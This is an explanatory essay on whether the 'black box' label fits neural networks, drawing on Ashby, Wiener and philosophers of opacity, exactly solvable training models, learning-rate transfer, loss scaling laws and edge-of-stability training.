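# Is the "black box" description of neural networks still accurate?

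## What "black box" means when said of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It usually starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights, and much smaller networks sort photographs or steer machinery. People commonly call all of them "black boxes", meaning roughly that nobody understands how they turn inputs into outputs.

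The phrase is odd, because very little about a network needs to be secret from the people who make it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list what an engineer must specify to train a network: an architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation), a dataset, an objective that measures performance on that data, and a rule for updating the weights. The engineer can write all of this down and log every intermediate number during training. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write. Yet the paper's introduction opens by calling deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "famously a black-box learning method". Both statements are defensible, which suggests that the phrase has more than one meaning.

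### The sealed box

The term comes from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer receives a sealed box, applies any voltage to its input terminals, observes the output terminals, and deduces what he can about the contents. Ashby's literal example was a faulty secret bomb-sight that somebody had to decide whether to send for repair or scrap without opening it. He also mentioned a telephone engineer running tests in the middle of a mass of working equipment, where the obstacle is the difficulty of taking the equipment apart rather than a sealed casing.

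Ashby imagined a box fallen from a flying saucer, which hums at 240 cycles a second until someone pushes a switch and the note rises to 480. The investigator has only a record of what he did and what followed. Ashby concluded that everything one can learn about a black box comes from rearranging such a record.

In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Norbert Wiener defined a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, "but for which we do not necessarily have any information of the structure". He defined a white box as a circuit whose designers built in the relation between input and output according to a plan. He warned that neither term had a settled usage.

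A trained neural network fits neither definition well. It is not a black box in Wiener's sense, because its owner has complete information about its structure. It is not quite a white box either, because engineers planned the wiring and the training, but the network learned the relation between input and output from examples. Wiener described a forerunner of this arrangement, in which a bank of white boxes receives the same random noise as a black box and adjusts its own proportions until it behaves as the black box does. He noted that the bank's internal structure may still be vastly different from the black box's, so reading every setting on the bank may not reveal how the black box works.

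### A network small enough to read

It helps to begin with a network about which nothing is obscure. The absolute value of a number x, written |x|, is the number without its minus sign, and

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The right-hand side is a neural network with two neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, which here is ReLU. One neuron multiplies x by a weight of 1, and the other multiplies it by −1. Together they form a layer, a group of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs. The output adds up their results, each with a weight of 1, so the whole network has four weights.

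Suppose the input is −3. The neuron with weight 1 receives −3 and outputs 0, the other neuron receives 3 and outputs 3, and the network's output is 3. The values 0 and 3 are the neurons' activations on this input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

A reader can say what each part of this network does: one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A reader can also prove that the network is correct for every number by checking two cases. If x is positive or zero, the sum is x + 0, and if x is negative, the sum is 0 + (−x).

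Nobody had to train this network, but one could. Write it with the weights left open,

f(x) = b₁·ReLU(a₁x) + b₂·ReLU(a₂x),

and collect examples of inputs with their correct outputs, such as 2 with 2 and −3 with 3. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, for instance the average squared error. Gradient descent then changes every weight w by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest:

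w ← w − η·∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a₁ = 1, b₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = −1, with the single example x = 2. The output is 1 where it should be 2, so the loss is 1. The derivative of the loss is −4 with respect to b₁ and −2 with respect to a₁. With η = 0.05, one step therefore moves b₁ to 0.7 and a₁ to 1.1, the output rises to 1.54, and the loss falls to about 0.21. Further steps bring the output as close to 2 as one likes.

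The run settles near a₁ = 1.19 and b₁ = 0.84, but any two positive numbers whose product is 1 give the same outputs, and the starting weights determine which pair training reaches. The only example was a positive number, so the neuron for negative inputs stayed at zero throughout and its weights never changed. If b₂ started at 0.2, the trained network returns 0.6 for −3. The loss on the training data is practically zero, yet the network is wrong for negative numbers, which are half of all numbers. This is a failure of generalisation, or performance on data that training did not use, and a reader can see its cause in the four weights.

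With billions of weights, the arithmetic is still much the same weighted sums, simple nonlinear functions and small steps that reduce the error, but a reader can no longer take it all in. A hundred ReLU neurons, given enough inputs, can be on or off in about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Nor can anyone check the network against a formula like |x|, because nobody can write down the correct function from letters to good replies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the data are complex and noisy, which rules out the clean assumptions that make a small problem tractable.

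### Four questions in one phrase

Because the tiny network is transparent in several ways at once, it is easy to miss that these ways differ. Someone who calls a network a black box may have any of four questions in mind. The access question is whether one can inspect the weights and activations. The mechanism question is what computation the trained weights carry out. The learning question is why training produced these weights and this performance. The guarantee question is what anyone can prove about the network's outputs on untested inputs.

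When a company sells access to a language model over the internet, its customers are in the same position as Ashby's engineer: they have only a record of inputs and outputs. The company's own staff can look at every weight, so the model is not a black box to them in Ashby's sense, but they may still be unable to say what most of those weights do.

Anyone can look inside an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. Someone who downloads it can record any activation, change any weight and run the model again. But the download is a very long list of numbers, with no explanation of what they compute. It may even be harder for the downloader than for the developer to work out how the model learned what it did, because many developers publish the weights without the training data.

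A small network with a few hundred neurons might turn sensor readings into steering commands. Engineers can sometimes prove that it never gives a particular dangerous command for any reading within a stated range. The proof requires access to the weights, but nobody has to know what any single neuron is for. The network is then not a black box with respect to that one guarantee, though its mechanism may be as poorly understood as a chatbot's. Predicting the results of learning doesn't require understanding the mechanism either, since an engineer may forecast how well a large model will score before training it and have no idea what its weights will compute.

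The other three questions are very hard to answer without access. That may be why people speak of "opening" the box as if access alone would answer them.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers of science discussed a version of this problem in computer simulation before today's neural networks existed. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". In a proof, these would be the steps that matter to its justification. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. On this account, opacity is a relation between a process and a person trying to follow it, which fits the customer and the staff of the language-model company rather well.

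The definition also sets a demanding standard. Almost any large simulation fails it, including a weather forecast, so it does not single out neural networks. It also depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" but no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A complete log of a network's activations is similar. If the relevant elements are quantities that nobody has yet defined, someone can have the whole record and still be unable to identify them.

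Humphreys attributes opacity partly to the speed of computers. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, disagrees because even the simplest sum on a modern machine runs too fast to follow, yet one can inspect it afterwards. Size is a better explanation. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to use each of 100 billion weights once. Creel's more important point is that even someone with time to check every step would not learn from this how the steps together produce the result.

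Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. It is needed, for example, to discover that a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope. She argues that a program can have any one of these without the others. With a small enough neural network, one can trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it, but still not know why it classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency, which is the mechanism question in different terms. She distinguishes the learning algorithm, which engineers know because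 they wrote it, from the procedure that the network has learned.

Her scheme has no separate category for guarantees, so they need their own heading. She notes that theorists have proved results about the perceptron, a very simple network from 1958, but that these results rarely carry over to the deep networks now in use.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is the reader's lack of technical training. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which optimises over a huge number of quantities at once, and the way people reason. Disclosure would remove the first and training the second, but neither would remove the third. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this mismatch as a variant of the opacity Humphreys described.

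Humphreys defines opacity relative to the person looking, and a mismatch also depends at least partly on that person. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the person's limits at all. This disagreement affects what one should expect of research, because better instruments and concepts might reduce opacity that comes from our limits but might not reduce opacity that has another origin.

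### Complexity or opacity

Simon and colleagues are firmly hopeful that a theory is possible. They write that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since the ingredients of training are visible but interact in a nonlinear system with an enormous number of parts. Ashby made much the same distinction seventy years earlier. In the preface to *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he treats systems "so large and complex" that one can study them only statistically, such as a brain or a society, separately from those that the observer cannot fully see. He considered only the latter black boxes. By that standard, a network on one's own computer belongs with brains and societies, and it is a mistake to call it a black box.

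This also removes most of the tension between the two sentences that Simon and colleagues wrote. They call deep learning a black-box method because no unified framework explains why it works, and they deny that it is opaque because nobody has hidden anything. The theory they hope for would explain training, and would describe coarse averages and typical behaviour more than worst cases, so even complete success would bear mainly on the learning question. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the research that looks for the computations inside trained networks, to provide most of the account of what particular parts of a network do.

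The company Imbue, which supports Simon's research, published an interview to accompany the paper. In it, Imbue's co-founder Josh Albrecht also uses a glass of water to answer the black-box worry. He says we do not know exactly how the water moves, but we know it will not jump out. Daniel Kunin, the paper's second author, is more cautious about the comparison with ordinary engineering. A bridge designer decides on the bridge itself and can work out how each decision affects whether it will fall, whereas someone who trains a network designs the process that produces it.

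The opposing view accepts that a network's internals are accessible but denies that this settles whether it is a black box. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that mathematics and code specify a network entirely, but still finds a "limited understanding of how or why" current systems work. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, make a broader complaint about the ideal of transparency, that people assume being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. On this view, Ashby's engineer minded the casing because it kept him from deciding whether he could rely on the bomb-sight, and he would be no better off with an open bomb-sight that nobody could explain or vouch for.

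Creel illustrates why this might matter with the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register some 600 million particle collisions a second and software keeps about 100 of them. Physicists there have considered using deep networks for part of the sorting. They could inspect every weight of such a network but could not reconstruct why it kept one collision and discarded another, and some called the prospect a nightmare. Telling them that the problem is complexity would be accurate but would not help them decide whether to trust the network.

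"Black box" may claim too much if it covers everything that people can see but cannot explain, since that would include the weather and most of biology. The two diagnoses also differ in practice, because a sealed box stays closed until someone opens it, whereas people can come to understand a complex system gradually, answering some questions about some networks before others. Physicists can be confident about the glass of water because they found quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that summarize what the molecules are doing. Nobody yet knows whether trained networks have such quantities, or whether knowing them would tell a physicist at the collider why a particular event was discarded.

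## Two kinds of network whose training can be solved exactly

For two kinds of network, theorists have found quantities that describe training roughly as temperature and pressure describe the glass of water. In a deep linear network, the strengths of a few patterns in the data follow a formula known before training starts. In a very wide network, a single table of numbers, computed from the random starting weights, determines the whole course of training. These solutions answer the learning question for the networks they cover. Neither kind would be used to build a chatbot, so much of the later work is about how far the answers apply to other networks.

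### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is what remains of an ordinary network when someone removes the nonlinear functions from its neurons. With two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, it computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x.

Multiplying the two matrices together gives a single layer that computes the same function, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. It does change the training, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the resulting training equations exactly, under certain conditions, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

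Their solution splits the task into components. Each component pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value, s, measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. For example, the inputs might be the names of living things and the outputs their properties. Animals and plants differ in many properties, so the component that distinguishes them has a large s. The component that distinguishes a robin from a canary has a small s because the two birds differ in few properties.

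Take a single component. Let a be the strength with which the first layer passes on the input pattern, and b the strength with which the second layer turns the result into the output pattern. The network's version of the component then has strength u = ab, and contributes ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2u, and

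τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This requires several assumptions. The inputs must be "whitened", or transformed so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. The starting weights must be small, equally strong in both layers, and aligned with the components so that the components don't interfere with one another. The training steps must also be small enough to treat as continuous motion.

The equation is the one biologists use for a population growing towards a limit. From a starting strength u₀, its solution is

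u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

an S-shaped curve. While u is small it grows slowly, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's tiny weight. Growth then speeds up, and it slows again as u approaches s. The component is half learned at

t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With u₀ = 0.01, a component with s = 3 is half learned at about 0.95τ, when one with s = 1 has reached only 6 per cent of its final strength. The weaker component is half learned at about 2.30τ. Reducing u₀ to one millionth separates these times further, to 2.49τ and 6.91τ, and at 4τ the strong component is practically complete while the weak one is at 0.3 per cent. The loss therefore falls in steps separated by long plateaus, and the network learns the strongest regularities in the data first.

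Real training does not start from aligned weights, so Saxe and colleagues also trained linear networks from small random weights, on 32 input patterns with features arranged in a tree. The measured curves stayed reasonably close to the formula. The curves for a network with a nonlinear function, tanh, did too, though Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depended on the problem. They also extended the theory to deeper networks and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with linear networks of up to 100 layers. When these networks started from aligned weights, the number of training steps levelled off as depth grew, and the best learning rate fell in inverse proportion to depth, as they had calculated.

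### Very wide networks

The other solution keeps the nonlinear neurons and simplifies the dependence on the weights instead. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their random starting values. As long as the weights stay close to where they started,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output on x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x.

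Training on one input also shifts the output on others, because they share weights. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

In the four-weight network trained on the single example x = 2, the output on 2 has a derivative of 2 with respect to b₁ and 1 with respect to a₁ at the starting weights, so K(2, 2) = 2² + 1² = 5. No weight affects the outputs on both 2 and −3, so K(2, −3) = 0, and training on 2 cannot correct the answer for −3. Based on the kernel, the first training step should raise the output on 2 from 1 to 1.5, and it actually rose to 1.54.

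Now let f and y stand for the lists of outputs and correct answers on all the training examples, and let K be the table of kernel values between every pair of them. If the loss is half the total squared error, continuous gradient descent gives

df/dt = −ηK(f − y).

If K also stays constant, the solution is

f_t − y = exp(−ηKt)(f₀ − y).

But K normally changes as the weights move. In the four-weight network, K(2, 2) rises from 5 to about 8.5 during training, so a formula that treats it as fixed is only approximate. In a network with n neurons per layer and outputs scaled by 1/√n, each weight needs to move only a little if n is large, because many weights contribute to each change in the output. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the random draw of starting weights and stays constant throughout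 training. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the spread of the starting weights.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how quickly finite networks approach this limit. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and the relative change in the kernel shrank almost in proportion to 1/n. They also gave the formula for an input x outside the training set:

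f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K⁻¹(I − exp(−ηKt))(y − f₀),

where K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. One can therefore calculate what the linearised network would answer at any moment without training it. The calculation is not cheap, since K has an entry for every pair of examples, or 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images.

The exponential formula also shows what such a network learns early. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of error across the training set that shrinks independently of the others, as exp(−ηλt), where λ is its eigenvalue. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next 0.00108, so the first pattern shrinks about 42 times as fast as the second. The first pattern is nearly constant across the images, so the network gets the average answer right long before it distinguishes the digits.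 When they trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to change their outputs along the second pattern alone, the wider networks followed the predicted path more closely.

This network learns strong patterns first, as the deep linear network does, but without the plateaus. Every error starts to shrink immediately, at a fixed rate, because the kernel is fully formed before training begins.

Theorists can also use the kernel to predict test error, averaged over random training sets. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) assigns each component of the function to be learned a "learnability", roughly the share of it that training recovers. The learnabilities sum to the number of training examples, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks, and components with large eigenvalues account for most of the total. According to Simon and colleagues, such calculations accurately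 predict the test error of linearised networks on arbitrary target functions if they take the structure of the inputs into account.

### Where each solution stops

A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has. It cannot learn |x|, for example, because any linear function that returns 3 for 3 must return −3 for −3. Saxe and colleagues expected their solution to describe some nonlinear networks early in training, when small weights keep the neurons in a nearly linear range, and to become less accurate later.

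The theory is still useful for studying how representations form. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) considered a network given red and blue squares and circles. If the network represents shape independently of colour, the direction from circle to square in its activations should be the same for red objects as for blue ones. They solved for how closely the two directions align throughout training, assuming a symmetrical dataset and an output layer that is always optimal. The alignment becomes perfect if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction between shape and colour, and otherwise remains imperfect.

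Yang and colleagues then extended the analysis to infinitely wide nonlinear networks. They proved that two common nonlinear functions, one of them ReLU, make the alignment weaker in a neuron layer's outputs than in the sums that go into it. They found evidence of the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. A prediction from a solvable network can therefore hold in a large one, but this prediction covers only one geometric property and explains little of what either model computes.

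The wide network has a different weakness, which is that it learns no features at infinite width. Feature learning requires at least that the hidden activations on a given input change during training. Jacot and colleagues noted that the change in each hidden activation shrinks as the width grows, though together the changes still alter the output. At infinite width, the network therefore fits the data using the features its random starting weights provide.

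This makes it a poor guide to how much data a real network needs. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compared a network trained to tell images of dogs from horses with its own kernels. Test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is here the number of training images. β was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the finite network at its starting weights. At those rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel, so the gap widens as the dataset grows.

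When Vyas and colleagues widened the network while holding the training set at 4,000 images, its error first fell, then rose towards the kernel's, so greater width narrowed the gap only by making the network worse. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' earlier report of excellent agreement between finite networks and their linearised versions. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. The equivalence holds when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, but in practice the number of examples is usually much larger.

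### Lazy and rich training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called any run in which the model behaves like its linear expansion around the starting weights "lazy training". They argued that width itself is not the cause, and showed that the scale of the output can produce lazy training in almost any model. If a network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output. The linear expansion is accurate over such a short distance.

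They demonstrated this by training a two-layer ReLU network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a smaller fixed one with three neurons, the teacher. In a two-dimensional version with 20 student neurons and 15 training points, they varied only the size of the student's starting weights. The student's neurons moved far and gathered along the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. Both students reached nearly zero training loss, so it would have been impossible to tell from the loss alone which one had found the teacher's features.

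With 100-dimensional inputs, 50 student neurons and 1,000 training points, the loss on new data rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at exactly the linearised model's loss. Theorists now call the regime in which neurons move and features change "rich". *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that the path between the two regimes can also be solved in deep linear networks.

Chizat and colleagues also trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The ordinary versions classified 89.7 and 91.0 per cent of test images correctly, and the lazy versions 61.7 and 56.7 per cent. This gap somewhat overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed, because the linearised problem was numerically difficult and the lazy networks fitted only 61 and 55 per cent of their training images. Chizat and colleagues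 cite another linearised network, designed to avoid that difficulty, that reached 77.4 per cent. A method using random features that never change reached 84.2 per cent, which is still below ordinary training.

If scale is what matters, a network can be made infinitely wide without becoming lazy. The kernel limit divides the sum over n neurons by √n. Dividing by n instead makes each neuron's contribution so small that the neurons must change substantially, on average, for the output to change. Theorists call this the mean-field limit because they track the distribution of the neurons rather than individual neurons. In the teacher-student experiment, the student's test error stayed close to zero at large widths under this scaling, but the student generalised poorly under the 1/√n scaling.

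The mean-field idea began with two-layer networks and now covers networks of any depth. Engineers use scaling rules derived from it to choose training settings for large models. But it has no equivalent of the exponential formula, because the distribution of neurons follows a nonlinear equation that theorists can solve only in special cases. The kernel may still be adequate for some practical work. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning (the further training of an already trained language model) stays close to the linearised regime.

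### Solvable models that do learn features

Since 2025, theorists have solved or partly solved a number of models that are nonlinear in both the inputs and the weights. Several explain why learning happens in steps. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) treats the neurons of a two-layer network with very small starting weights as initially "dormant". A dormant neuron's weights turn towards whatever best matches the remaining error, but are still too small to affect the output. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active, and the active neurons jointly reduce the loss until it stops falling. The neurons that are still dormant then repeat the process on the error that is left.

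Kunin and colleagues used this procedure to calculate the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss, and the results matched experiments on several architectures, including a network trained on modular addition. Their proof that the procedure agrees with gradient descent as the starting weights approach zero covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, and a general proof remains open.

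Large models usually improve along smooth curves, but a smooth curve can be the sum of many separate steps. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) showed how in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their student network learns from a teacher with many neurons of unequal importance, and they calculated a sharp time at which it learns each one. When the importance of the teacher's neurons falls off as a power law, the separate drops in loss add up to a smooth power law in the total loss. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) establishes similar laws for networks whose neurons square their inputs.

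Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied how many examples a network needs to learn a feature. In their simplest case, the inputs are random points in d dimensions, and the correct answer is the square of the input's position along one hidden direction. They calculated that a single neuron trained by gradient descent from a random start should find this direction once it has about 6.0 examples per dimension. This agreed well with simulations in up to 4,000 dimensions. The best known efficient method needs only 0.5 examples per dimension.

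The same calculation explains "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Above the threshold, the loss surface develops a downhill direction towards the hidden feature, but the slope is slight at first, so the neuron takes a long time to follow it. Montanari and Wang proved that this direction appears. Their argument that it governs later training is heuristic and rests on the simulations.

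Most of these models have two layers and take random inputs that, unlike text or photographs, have no structure. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) solves the training of a class of networks in which a continuous flow replaces the separate layers, but it describes the training of deeper networks on complex data as an open challenge.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues judged that each nonlinear model captured a slice of the subject and that "no unified framework has emerged". The nearest thing to one came in August. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, showed that 17 models which theorists had studied separately are cases of a single expression,

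f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Tr[WWᵀA(x)],

where W holds the weights, f₀(x) is the output when they are all zero, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and A(x) is a matrix that one can compute from the architecture before training. The two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues has exactly this form. In favourable cases the training follows the equations that ecologists use for competing species, an extension of the single-population equation for u, and it produces both abrupt steps and smooth power laws in training time.

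For most architectures, though, the expression is only the leading term of an expansion around zero weights. It requires smooth neurons, which excludes ReLU, and it becomes less accurate as the weights grow. In a language model, attention selects which earlier words to use, but the weights that make this selection enter the expansion only at fourth order. To leading order, an attention layer therefore just averages over all the words it receives.

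## Predicting the training of large models from small ones

Theorists have solved the training of deep linear networks but not of large language models. Developers can still forecast parts of a large model's training. Because a full-sized run costs too much to repeat, they use runs on much smaller models to choose its settings and estimate its final loss. Some of these forecasts come from theory, and others are curves fitted to measurements.

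### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Before training starts, an engineer has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent does not adjust. The learning rate η is among the most troublesome. If it is too small, the run wastes computation, and if it is too large, the loss can diverge. The best value changes with the size of the model, so the best of several values tried on a small model may not be the best for a large one. Simon and colleagues reproduce an example with transformers, the kind of network behind language models, in which the best learning rate under the standard rules falls as the network gets wider.

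A neuron in a hidden layer of width n adds up n activations, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Engineers compensate by making the starting weights about 1/√n in size. During training, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so the changes to the weights line up with the activations and their effects add up instead of partly cancelling.

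Most language models train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales every weight's step to a size of roughly η. One step therefore changes the neuron's sum by about

η(|h₁| + … + |hₙ|) ≈ ηn,

if a typical activation has size 1. Suppose a search finds that 0.004 works best at width 256. Each step then moves the sum by about 256 × 0.004, or roughly 1. At width 4,096 the same rate would move it by about 16, which swamps whatever the neuron was computing. The wider network has 16 times the width, so the remedy is to divide the rate by 16. This gives 0.00025, and the sum again moves by about 1.

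Other layers need other rules. A neuron in the first layer receives the same number of inputs however wide the network is, so its rate can stay where it was. The output needs scaling by 1/n instead of 1/√n, the same change that keeps a very wide network from becoming lazy. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the full set in 2021 and called it the maximal update parametrization, or μP. They wrote the learning rate as

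η = η₀·n^c,

where η₀ does not depend on width, and asked which exponents c keep training stable but not trivial as n goes to infinity. Every such choice leads to either lazy or rich training, and μP is the one that leads to rich training.

Once the width is separated out, an engineer can tune η₀ on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3. They searched for settings on a network of width 256 with about 40 million weights, then trained a network of width 4,096 with 6.7 billion weights, 168 times as many. The search used 7 per cent as much computation as the large run. The resulting model beat the published scores of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3. The two runs may have differed in other ways, so the result is better evidence that the transferred settings were good than that they were the best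 available.

The theory does not fully explain this success. It describes networks of infinite width, but transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a width small enough to experiment with. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few summary statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best settings. Theorists have since extended the approach to depth.

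Similar rules cover the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. With plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps barely changes the path of training. For Adam and its relatives, the learning rate should in theory grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs a rate twice as large. These rules let an engineer move a run to different hardware without searching for a new learning rate. They don't determine the best batch size, which depends on how much extra computation the engineer is willing to use to finish sooner.

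### Forecasting the loss

Developers can also forecast how good a model will be, at least as measured by its loss on new text. Within one family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For the number of weights N, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) fitted

L(N) = (N_c/N)^α,

with N_c a constant and α about 0.076. If data are plentiful, ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84. On a chart with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line, so a developer can train a series of small models, draw the line through them and extend it.

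The fitted laws have needed revision. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should spend most of it on a larger model, making it more than five times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that model and dataset should grow in roughly equal proportion, by a factor of about three each. They fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. E is a floor that no amount of either can lower. Their values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

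DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, and most of the avoidable part comes from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues spent a similar amount of computation on Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and it did beat Gopher on most benchmarks. A loss of 1.94 means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average.

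In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published chart, refitted the same formula, and got a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. Their version predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original values, although the two floors differ by 0.13. The data evidently determine the curve much better near the models people have trained than far beyond them, and the individual constants are less reliable than the forecasts made from them.

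Nobody knows why the loss follows power laws or what sets the exponents. Some explanations are based on the geometry of the data, others on networks storing more features than they have neurons. Another assumes that tasks have many parts whose importance also follows a power law, as in the student network that Ren and colleagues analysed. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet predict the exponents robustly across realistic settings, despite recent progress, and they regard such predictions as the decisive test for any explanation. For now, a developer with a new architecture or new kind of data has to measure the exponents again.

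### Training at the edge of stability

The solutions for linear and very wide networks treat training as continuous motion, but real training takes steps of finite size. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss surface, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηλx_t = (1 − ηλ)x_t.

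The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature λ means λ < 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the weight overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

A network's loss surface curves differently in different directions, and theorists call the largest curvature its sharpness. The textbook advice is to choose a learning rate η small enough to keep the threshold, 2/η, above the sharpness. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 photographs at various learning rates, using the whole dataset for every step. In each case the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling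 over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

These runs would have diverged on a simple valley. A network with four weights can show what can prevent divergence. When the network for |x| was trained on the single example x = 2 with η = 0.05, it settled near a₁ = 1.19 and b₁ = 0.84. The sharpness at any solution of that problem is 8(a₁² + b₁²), which is about 17 here. The run was stable because this is well below the threshold of 40.

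With η = 0.12 the threshold drops to 16.7, and training can no longer settle on that pair, but it can settle where the two weights are closer to equal, since a₁ = b₁ = 1 has a sharpness of 16. The training steps move the weights in that direction. Each step multiplies a₁² − b₁² by 1 − (4ηe)², where e is the error in the output, so large errors make the weights more equal. From the same start, a₁² − b₁² falls from 0.75 to 0.49 in five steps, while the output swings between about 2.4 and 1.5. In the slower run it fell only to 0.71.

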